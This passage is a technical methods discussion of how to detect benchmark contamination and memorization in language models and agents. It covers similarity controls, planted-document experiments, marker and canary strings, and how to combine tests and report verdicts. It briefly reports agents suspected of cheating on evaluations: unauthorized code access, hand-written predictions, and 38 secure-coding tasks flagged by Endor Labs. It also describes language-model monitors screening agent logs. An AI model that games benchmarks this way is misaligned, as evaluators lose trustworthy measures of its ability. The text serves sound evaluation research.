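Both checks lack a control group of independent solutions to the same task. A similarity of 50% could be strong evidence of copying if such solutions usually score 10%, but weak evidence if they often score 50%. Anthropic instructs a model to discount what any competent programmer would write, which leaves the model to judge how much similarity to expect without copying.

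Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016), in *How Are Functionally Similar Code Clones Syntactically Different?*, measured the similarity of independent solutions to problems in Google Code Jam, a programming contest. They collected 2,800 accepted programs in Java and C and compared those that solved the same problem, using the tools ConQAT and Deckard. They found no pair whose whole files were similar in structure, and the tools found a similar passage in fewer than 16% of pairs.

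CCCD, a tool meant to detect programs that do the same thing in different ways, found almost none of the pairs, although its developers had reported that it found 92% of Type-4 clones in earlier tests. Wagner and colleagues examined 70 pairs by hand and found that the programs differed in their algorithms, data structures, object-oriented design, libraries, and input and output handling.

These results show that two programs can solve the same problem without looking alike, so a match across a whole file is hard to dismiss as a coincidence. But they don't provide a similarity cutoff for other tasks. Kaggle notebooks are likely to be more similar because entrants use the same few libraries and start from the same public examples, and a two-line bug fix may have only one sensible form.

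An evaluator therefore needs independent solutions to the same task, or at least to the same kind of task:

| Task | Source of independent solutions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competition | Code that different winning teams published only after the deadline | Teams may have started from the same public notebook |
| Paper replication | Replications by people who did not use the authors' code | Few papers have any |
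| Bug fix | Fixes by programmers who have not seen the original | Expensive for a large benchmark |
| Any of these | The same model's solutions to tasks created after its training cutoff | New tasks may be harder or use different libraries |

Ordinary public notebooks are a poor control on Kaggle, because entrants often copy and edit one another's work. Including these copies would make high similarity look normal and hide copying by the agent. Removing every pair that looks similar would make ordinary similarity look like copying, since some independent solutions are alike. A better approach is to choose the control notebooks by author and publication date.

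The control solutions also need the same number of comparisons as the agent's code. Suppose only 1% of pairs of independent notebooks have a similarity above 40%. If an evaluator compares an agent's script with 50 notebooks and keeps the highest score, the chance that this score exceeds 40% is about 39%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The evaluator should therefore compare each control solution with the same 50 notebooks, leaving out the solution itself, and record its highest score. The agent's highest score is suspicious only if it would be unusual among the controls' highest scores.

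The most useful control for Anthropic's screen would be to run the same detectors on patches for bugs that developers fixed after the model's training cutoff. Any flagged patches would be false positives, so the fraction flagged would give the false positive rate at the 0.7 threshold.

The cutoff should also detect real copies. An evaluator can test this by giving an agent a winning notebook and asking it to rewrite the code in its own style. If most of the rewrites score below the cutoff, a low score for the agent being tested is weak evidence that it didn't copy.

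### Copying from memory or from a file

An agent's code may match the original because the agent found a copy during the run, for example in an installed package, in the repository's version history or on a website. Such a match is not a sign of memorization. An evaluator can prevent it by removing a copy stored on the machine, but this doesn't help if the model has memorized the code.

To tell the two apart, an evaluator can take these steps:

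1. Before the run, search the machine for distinctive passages from the original code, including in installed packages and version histories.
2. During the run, record every file the agent reads, every download and the output of every command.
3. Afterwards, search this record for each passage that matches the original, and note whether the agent saw it before writing it.
4. If it did, remove the source and run the agent again.

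If the same passage appears in the second run, the agent didn't need the file. The match could then come from memory or be a coincidence, and the evaluator can use the independent solutions to judge which is more likely. Some cases involve both memory and a file. For example, an agent might remember the name of a paper's repository and then download it.

Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to read the logs and code of every medal-winning attempt. It checked whether the agent had written its predictions by hand, called another language model for help, or tried to access code or data without permission. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning attempts for writing predictions by hand and 11.8% of Llama 3.1 405B's for unauthorized access. Human reviewers found that all these flags were false alarms. A model can therefore narrow down which logs to read, but a person should check what it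 flags.

Anthropic used a similar check when it tested Mythos Preview with web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. It blocked websites known to discuss the questions, had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript for answers taken from such sites, and counted confirmed cases as wrong.

These checks only cover what an agent looks up. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 secure-coding tasks and reported confirmed cheating on 38 of them. It attributes almost all of these cases to fixes the model had memorized from the original projects, and notes that no instruction in the prompt can prevent this. But security fixes can be very short, so a count like this depends on how much overlap the evaluator accepts as proof.

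## Testing detectors on documents planted in training data

To count a detector's mistakes, an evaluator must know which documents the model trained on. For a commercial model, the evaluator can easily find documents that were definitely not in the training data (non-members), such as a report written yesterday, but can rarely find similar documents that definitely were (members). When a developer has published its whole training corpus, as for the models tested by Shi and colleagues, the members are known, but the evaluator must still find non-members that match them. Planting documents solves both problems because the experimenter chooses the documents and randomly selects which of them the model trains on.

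### The experiment

1. Collect documents of the same kind, such as several hundred research reports. Search the rest of the training data for copies of them and delete any that turn up.
2. Hold a lottery that gives each document 0, 1, 4, 16 or more copies. The documents with no copies are the non-members.
3. Check that a blind baseline cannot tell the groups apart.
4. Scatter the copies at random among ordinary training text, and train the model.
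5. Hand all the documents to someone who does not know the lottery's result. That person runs the detector with a cutoff fixed in advance.
6. Reveal the result, calculate the false-positive rate, and plot the share of members flagged against the number of copies.

The plot is more useful than one overall detection rate, which depends on how many copies the experimenter happened to plant.

### Hubble

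*Hubble* (2025), by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, carries out this experiment in full pretraining. Its eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They form four matched pairs, and in each pair only one model was also trained on inserted texts. These include short passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, court cases, chats, and questions from tests such as MMLU, but no machine learning papers or repositories. For most kinds of text, each text was inserted between 0 and 256 times. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus.

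The table gives AUCs for passages from little-read books, on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies of each member | Average loss | Zlib | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.530 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.551 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.949 |
| All members together | 0.629 | 0.622 | 0.666 |

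All three scores are close to chance with one copy and almost perfect with 64, so the bottom row doesn't describe any of the other rows well. Min-K%++ does best up to 16 copies and worst after that.

Memorization depends on the number of copies of a text relative to the size of the corpus. With the same inserted texts, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every measure than those trained on 100 billion, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. Larger models memorized texts after fewer copies.

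Memorization also depends on when in training the planted documents appear. In six further models, all the insertions fell within one half or one quarter of training. The finished model had not memorized documents inserted only in the first quarter, but it memorized those inserted only in the last quarter more than a model trained on them throughout. A model may therefore have trained on a paper early and retain no trace that these tests can find.

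### The effect of exposure on a score

A detector can correctly identify that a model was exposed to a benchmark without showing whether the exposure inflated its score. *LeakScale* (Singh, September 2026) measured the effect on the score directly. Each of its 2,048 tasks is a database query or a short Python function with one value missing. The model chooses among four values, and only an invented registry determines which is correct, so a model that has not seen the registry can only guess.

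For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Every task therefore has a score with exposure and a score without it, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Accuracy without exposure was about 25%, as expected from guessing. The table gives the gain from exposure in percentage points.

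| Model and language | Original task | Reworded task | Task with renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain, so an evaluator can't assume that a reworded benchmark is clean.

The sizes of the gains are weak evidence about other benchmarks. Each answer appeared 64 times in the adapter's training data, which is a lot, but Singh ran the adapters at only 28 to 44% of full strength, and different settings would probably have given different gains. Choosing one of four values is also far easier than replicating a paper, where an agent that remembers one setting still has most of the work to do. Most earlier contamination experiments have a similar limitation because they used multiple-choice tests,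 as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* points out. An experiment closer to paper replication would train one adapter on the authors' code for half of a set of papers and another on the code for the other half, then compare complete agent runs.

### Random marker strings

An author who has not yet published a repository or benchmark can plant something in it that makes an exact test possible later:

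1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same length.
2. Draw one at random, put it in the files, and keep the other 999 private.
3. When a new model comes out, calculate its loss on all 1,000 strings in the same context, and rank them.

Zhang and colleagues propose this ranking test for randomly chosen text. A model not trained on the files has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking the planted string first, so a first-place ranking has a p-value of 0.001. A third-place ranking has a p-value of 0.003. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) applies the same ranking to the secret keys behind watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a text's wording.

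A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if the model had not trained on the marked data, not the probability that it had not trained on them. If 1,000 authors tested a model that had trained on none of their repositories, about 50 would get a p-value below 0.05. *PuzzleMark* (2026), which describes a way to watermark code datasets, wrongly treats such a p-value as 95% confidence that a model trained on the marked data.

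The test rarely produces false positives, but it can easily miss documents that a model was trained on. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, added random strings to documents and trained small models on them. Strings were easier to detect when they were longer or appeared in more documents, though the benefit of adding documents was slight beyond about 200. Detection was harder with a larger corpus, but using a larger model offset this.

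They also tested BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on hashes already in its training data, because hashes are nearly random strings. Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred more than about 90 times. One 128-character hash was clearly detectable after only 12 occurrences. Two others occurred many times but were hard to detect because most of their occurrences were in a single document.

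A detector will probably miss a single marker in a README file. An author could put the same long string in a comment in every source file, or in every task of a benchmark, and forks would add more copies. But a model developer may weaken the signal by deleting comments, removing near-duplicate files or joining a repository's files into one long document. The author should also deposit a dated checksum of the list of candidate strings and the random draw from it, so that others can verify that the string was chosen before the test.

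The ranking requires token probabilities. An author who has only the model's written output can give the model the start of the marker and ask for the rest. If the hidden part is six random digits, a model that was not trained on the marker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing them on each attempt. This version works only if the model has memorized the marker verbatim.

### Canary strings

A canary string looks much like a marker, but it is meant to help developers find files and leave them out of training. BIG-bench, a collection of tests from 2022, includes a unique string in its files for this purpose. A canary has to be public to work, unlike a marker, which works best if nobody notices it.

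Filtering by canary is unreliable. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports dropping documents that contained the BIG-bench canary or a similar one. Yet *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Claude Opus 4.5 among several models that can reproduce the BIG-bench canary. The list also includes Gemini 3 Pro, but its developer, Google, filters out the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering by canary.

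An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, concludes from the reproduced string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. However, the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, so a model could have learned it without seeing any test questions.

Canaries also get lost when people rewrite the material. On one competition problem, Claude Opus 4.5's working led to 60,671, but it then gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic found that reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers had remained in the training data despite its filters. It asks authors to attach canaries to their benchmarks, and users to attach them to model-written answers.

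An author can include both a canary and a marker. If a developer filters out files containing the canary, the marker is removed with them, and a negative test for the marker is correct. Different parts of a benchmark should have different strings. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses one string for both its public repository and its private tasks, so a model that reproduces it could have learned it from either. Only six of that string's 28 characters are random. The rest spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary", which a model could guess.

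### How far the results carry over

Whether a given model memorizes planted text can depend on how the training examples are set up. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted secret four-digit codes in emails and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite the emails. If the prompt contained the code, the model learned to copy it and hardly memorized it, even after many repetitions. The model had to memorize the code to produce the right output if the prompt did not show it.

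Codes planted twice were detectable when the same run included others planted up to 64 times, but not when every code was planted twice, though the runs also differed in their total number of planted examples. A lottery that mixes different numbers of copies, like the one above, may therefore exaggerate how detectable the rarest documents are. Wei and colleagues found little interference in the Hubble models, but they compared different kinds of text, not different numbers of copies.

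Comparing two models shows that a detection curve can transfer poorly from one to the other. The figures for CroissantLLM, a small open model whose training data included planted machine-written sequences, come from the 2024 review by Meeus and colleagues.

| | Hubble 8B | CroissantLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Training tokens | 500 billion | 3 trillion |
| Copies of each planted text | 64 | 1,000 |
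| Copies per billion tokens | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| AUC of average loss | 0.996 | 0.592 |

Dilution can't explain this gap, since the planted texts made up a larger share of CroissantLLM's training data. Its smaller size is probably part of the reason, but the texts and training methods also differed. Frontier models have more parameters than either model, which should make detection easier, but also far more training data, which should make it harder. Their developers rarely disclose either number. Zhang and colleagues argue that a low false-positive rate measured in the laboratory holds only for the models and documents tested, and these results are consistent with that.

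Natural copies are also less uniform than planted ones. A well-known paper may be in the training data as two preprint versions, a conference version and a dozen summaries, rather than as 15 identical copies. The summaries repeat the findings but not the wording, so they should affect recall more than token probabilities. In a variant of the Hubble experiment, models that saw biographies only in paraphrase could supply personal details from them. An evaluator should therefore validate recall tests with planted summaries as well as originals.

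The Hubble experiments also leave a gap on document length, because each text inserted in the training data fitted into a single training sequence of 2,048 tokens, while a 30-page paper would span several. The best evidence on whole papers is the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, in which detectors rarely identified a paper the model had seen only once.

Fine-tuning experiments are likely to overstate how well detectors work on pretraining data, because the planted documents make up more of the data and the model is trained on them last. Meeus and colleagues consider it an open question how such results translate to larger models and datasets.

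### A validation that an evaluator can afford

Training the Hubble models took about 200,000 GPU hours. Fine-tuning an open model costs far less, and it can still expose a bad detector:

1. Collect 300 unpublished documents from as many different projects, such as 150 internal research reports and 150 notebooks.
2. Pair similar documents and toss a coin for each pair, putting one document in half A and the other in half B. Run a blind baseline on the two halves.
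3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on half A and another on half B, each mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary text. As in LeakScale, every document is then a member for one model and a non-member for the other.
4. Do this once with one copy of each document and again, from the original model, with eight. Separate runs avoid the interference that Schwarzschild and colleagues found.
5. Have someone who does not know the halves run the detector on all four models and on the original one, where it should find no difference between A and B.

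*When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) is a useful model for a larger version. For each fine-tuning set, it drew 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members from one shuffled pool of arXiv documents, or 1,500 of each from GitHub. It also ran a blind classifier as a check.

With 300 documents, there are 300 non-member results for each number of copies. If the detector flags none of them, its false-positive rate in this setting is probably below 1% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With 60 documents and no false positives, the upper limit would be about 5%. Both limits assume the results are independent, so the documents should come from different projects.

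Passing this test would not establish the detector's error rates on a commercial model. The fine-tuned model was trained on the documents last, and it may be much smaller than the commercial model. Unpublished reports also have no summaries, quotations or forks online, so the test can't measure how often the detector would flag a famous paper when the model was trained only on second-hand material about it. The test also would not show whether an agent uses what it has memorized.

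Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If the detector flags many documents that were not in the training data, the evaluator should drop it or set a stricter cutoff and test that cutoff on new documents. If it misses most documents that appeared eight times at the very end of training, its failure to flag a paper from 2024 is very weak evidence that the paper was absent from a model's training data.

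## Reaching a verdict on a benchmark task

After a positive test, the probability that a model trained on a document still depends on how likely exposure was beforehand. An evaluator who has run several tests must combine their results, and separately determine whether memorization changed the benchmark score.

### Starting from the base rate

If a share π of the tested documents are members, the precision of a test is

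precision = TPR × π ÷ (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates. The table applies this to a test that flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members.

| Members among the tested documents | Chance that a flagged document is a member | Chance that an unflagged document is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 91% | 48% |
| 5% | 34% | 4.6% |

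When one document in twenty is a member, about two thirds of the flagged documents are false positives. The evaluator learns almost nothing from a negative result in any row, because the test misses 90% of members.

Researchers often require a false-positive rate of 1% or less to make positive results reliable. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that this ignores how rare members usually are. A very strict cutoff can sometimes compensate for this rarity. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), most attacks stopped being a threat once non-members outnumbered members by more than ten to one, but one attack still identified a few members with close to 100% precision.

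Published papers and Kaggle solutions are less likely to have this problem, since they appear on the websites that developers collect text from. An evaluator can estimate the base rate by searching public corpora for a sample of similar documents. If 80 of 100 papers from the same conference appear in crawls from before the model's training cutoff, 80% is a better starting point than 50%, though the developer may have filtered some out. With a base rate that high, a weak membership test adds little, and the evaluator's time is better spent testing recall and use.

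### Combining related tests

A positive result from the test above multiplies the odds of membership by 10 (10% ÷ 1%). If the odds start at 1 to 19, two independent positives would multiply them by 100 and give a probability of 84%. But average loss and Min-K% are not independent, because they use the same token probabilities and both tend to flag text that is easy to predict. Suppose that, among the texts the first test flagged, the second also flags 60% of the members and 50% of the non-members. The two positives then multiply the odds by only 12, and the probability is 39%.

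*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that attacks using similar signals tended to correctly identify the same members. Agreement between two such tests is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between, for example, a recall test and a comparison of the agent's code.

Combining p-values requires the same caution. Fisher's method, a standard way to do it, assumes the tests are independent. It turns two p-values of 0.02 into 0.0035, but if the two tests always agree, the combined p-value should still be 0.02. According to *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024), ignoring dependence often severely distorts the error rate. The simplest safe alternative is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, giving 0.04 here. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) notes that this method requires no assumption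 about how the tests are related.

It is usually better to combine the scores first and calculate one p-value afterwards. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, do this for long documents:

1. Combine several membership scores for each passage into one, using weights fitted on known members and non-members.
2. Compare the passage with passages from unseen documents to get a p-value, p.
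3. Convert each p to cot(πp), where π is now the usual constant, and average the results over the document.
4. Rank the document's average among those of other unseen documents.

The conversion gives a lot of weight to the few passages with very low p-values. If one of eight passages has a p-value of 0.001 and the rest have 0.5, the first contributes 318 to the total and the others contribute zero. Because the last step compares whole documents, correlation between passages doesn't cause extra false positives.

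On arXiv papers from the Pile, with a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters, this method detected 15.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Simple averaging detected 7.4%, although its AUC was about the same. If one paper in twenty is a member, only 45% of the papers this method flags at that threshold would be members. The first step also requires known members, which an outside evaluator would struggle to find.

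The evaluator must choose the scoring formula before seeing how the suspect document ranks. Trying ten formulas and reporting the one that most strongly suggests memorization would raise the false-positive rate above the stated rate.

Tests can also give very different results for the same questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) examined 513 MMLU questions. A web search flagged 13.8% of them, while recall probes flagged 72.5% on average across six models. Reddy and Karmakar regard the methods as converging because both rank the four subject categories in the same order. But the 72.5% is a poor estimate of memorization. The probes flagged a question if the model could fill in one missing word, which is often possible from context, and the baseline was picking a word at random rather than success on unseen questions.

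### Correcting for many documents

An evaluator who tests 75 competitions at a false-positive rate of 1% has a 53% chance of flagging at least one by mistake if the model saw none of them and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni method keeps this chance below 5% by requiring a p-value of 0.00067 or less for each competition. That takes at least 1,499 comparison documents, because the smallest possible p-value with n documents is 1/(n + 1).

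The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of non-members among the flagged documents, for example to 10%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to membership tests in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*. The basic version sorts the p-values of the m documents from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank r with r × 10% ÷ m. It then flags the last document whose p-value is within its limit, along with every document ranked before it.

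| Rank | P-value (invented) | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.08 | No |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.10 | No |

In tests on WikiMIA, Liu and colleagues set a 5% limit on the share of flagged texts that were non-members, and the measured share was 4.9%. But their comparison texts came from the same source as the non-members they were testing, which is rarely possible for a real benchmark. When Niu and colleagues filled the comparison set for medical records with unusually long answers, the share of false identifications exceeded their 10% limit in one setting. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to several models tested on the same benchmark.

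A verdict on a whole benchmark can be much firmer than a verdict on any one of its tasks. Niu and colleagues built collections of arXiv papers in which half the papers were members. Their collection-level test detected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. In the same collections, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure identified fewer than 10% of the member papers.

### Testing whether memory affects the score

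The most direct way to test whether a model is using memorized material is to change the task so that memory helps less, then see if the score falls. Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions in MLE-bench by hand, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text that wasn't strictly necessary. GPT-4o, using the AIDE agent program, won medals in 8.5 ± 0.6% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4 ± 1.0% with the rewritten ones (± standard error).

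Chan and colleagues correctly report no significant difference, but the experiment could have missed a fairly large one. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.4 points, over a quarter of the original score, to a rise of 2.2. To narrow the interval to one point either way, the rewritten benchmark would need about 77 runs instead of 10, and the score for the originals would have to be equally precise. Each run can take 1,800 GPU hours.

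GPT-4o might also have recognized a competition from its data files, whose column names can be distinctive. A remembered technique could help with either description.

Changing the correct answer makes a stronger test, because a memorized answer is then wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports such a test on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from arXiv papers. Anthropic had searched the pretraining data for distinctive answers and found most of the question-answer pairs there. Its researchers then altered 100 items by hand. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might ask about the second-lowest instead.

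Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score. This is an example of exposure without an obvious benefit, but the higher scores suggest that the altered items were slightly easier. A five-point difference in difficulty could hide a gain from memory of up to five points. With only 100 items and accuracy around 86%, random variation could also shift the difference in scores by nearly 10 points either way, or somewhat less if the same items tend to be hard in both versions.

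Anthropic omitted another image benchmark, MMMU-Pro, from the system card. Many of its images were in the training data, and too few of its questions could be altered without changing their difficulty. Declining to report a score is a reasonable verdict when no adequate test is available.

If scores fall, an evaluator still needs to know whether the alteration made the tasks harder. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions so that they referred to key subjects indirectly, and average accuracy fell by 7.0 points. They interpret this as reliance on familiar wording, but indirect questions can be harder even without memorization. The largest falls, 19.8 points in law and ethics, correspond to about three questions per model. An evaluator could alter some unseen tasks in the same way, as Chen and colleagues did for SWE-bench, to see how far scores fall without memorization.

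Another approach is to measure how well a model scores from memory alone by removing its tools for running code, as Ye and colleagues did for ReplicationBench. All the scores without the tools were below 9%, but the scores with them were low too. GPT-5 scored at most 2.5% without the tools and 18% with them, while o3 scored up to 8.3% without them and 16% with them. Memory and guessing could therefore account for up to half of o3's score. Subtracting the lower score from the higher one would not give a score free of memorization, because o3 may also be able to solve some of the remembered tasks properly.

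### An invented case

This example is invented. A benchmark asks agents to replicate a paper from March 2025 without using its public repository, and the task states the accuracy to reach. The model under test has a training cutoff of January 2026, and its interface returns only text. For comparison, the evaluator has 99 papers with repositories, all first published after the cutoff.

Before querying the model, the evaluator decides on three tests of recall and requires a p-value below 0.017 (0.05 ÷ 3) from each. The agent then attempts the task 20 times in its original form and 20 times in an altered version, which uses another dataset on which the repository's settings work badly.

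| Test | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Search of public corpora | A crawl from 2025 contains the paper and most of the code | Exposure is likely |
| Token probabilities | Not available | No evidence |
| Continuing passages from the paper | Ranks 31st of 100 papers, p = 0.31 | No sign of verbatim memorization |
| Continuing the repository's code | Ranks 2nd of 100 repositories, p = 0.02 | Suggestive, but above the threshold |
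| Recalling settings that the task omits | 4 of 10 correct with a guess rate of 10%, p = 0.013 | Evidence of recall |
| Comparing the agent's code with the repository | Overlap ranks 8th among this task and 19 newer ones, p = 0.40 | No sign of large-scale copying |
| Altering the task | 12 of 20 attempts succeed on the original and 9 of 20 on the altered version | Inconclusive |

If the guess rate were 15% instead of 10%, the recall result would have a p-value of 0.05 and miss the threshold. The result on the altered task is even less certain, because the 95% interval around the 15-point fall in success runs from a rise of 16 points to a fall of 46.

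While reading the logs, the evaluator also notices that the agent set a clipping value to 0.37 in 14 of the 20 original attempts, without trying any other value. The repository uses 0.37, but neither the paper nor the task mentions it, and the agent had not read it in any file. Common libraries use other defaults. The evaluator did not plan this check, so the match should not receive a p-value, but it is hard to explain without memorization.

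A fair conclusion would be:

> The model probably trained on this paper and its code, because both were in a public crawl before the model's training cutoff. It recalled some settings not given in the task and used at least one of them in most attempts. The evaluator found no sign that it copied large parts of the repository. The effect on its success rate is unknown, because the results are consistent with either no benefit or a large one.

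The verdict "The model memorized the paper" would be misleading, because the continuation test on the paper's text was negative. "No significant contamination" would be worse, because it would report an inconclusive result as a negative one.

The evaluator also has to decide how to count flagged tasks in the benchmark's overall score. Suppose the agent solves 8 of 20 tasks, including 3 of the 5 that the tests flag. Its score is 40% on all tasks, 33% on the 15 unflagged ones and 25% if the flagged tasks earn no credit. Reporting all three figures is better than choosing one. If the flags depend on a cutoff, the evaluator can repeat the calculation at several cutoffs, as Anthropic did for SWE-bench. The agent's score without contamination could still be below 25%, because the tests may have missed other contaminated tasks.

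### What to report

Few published evaluations provide enough detail to judge such a verdict. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato audited 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026). Only 5% fully addressed whether the training data contained test items, and none fully addressed whether it contained the source material behind those items, which is the main concern for replication benchmarks. These percentages are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

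A report on a benchmark task should state:

- **Model:** the exact version and checkpoint, its stated training cutoff, and the agent program and tools it used.
- **Access:** whether the evaluator had the training corpus, weights, token probabilities or only written output.
- **Documents:** which versions of the paper, code or posts the evaluator tested, and in what format.
- **Comparison texts:** their number, source and dates, and how well a blind baseline could distinguish them from the suspect documents.
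- **Decisions made in advance:** the scoring formula, thresholds and task alterations, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them.
- **Results:** every test attempted, including negative and abandoned ones, with error rates, confidence intervals and the number of refused or blocked replies.
- **Claim:** whether the evidence concerns exposure, recall or use, and which of these nobody tested.

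Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an answer if the evaluator says whether the answer can't be verified, wasn't checked, or is being kept confidential by the developer. Separating these reasons is useful because an outside evaluator often can't find out what was in the training data, but can nearly always alter a task or read an agent's logs.

If nobody has tested for contamination, the report can still describe the score accurately. *AgentGA* tells readers to interpret its Kaggle results as performance "given whatever public prior knowledge the underlying models bring", rather than as evidence of solving each task from scratch. It also compares agents built on the same model, so both have the same potential exposure. This makes the comparison fairer, although one agent program may still be better at getting the model to use what it remembers.
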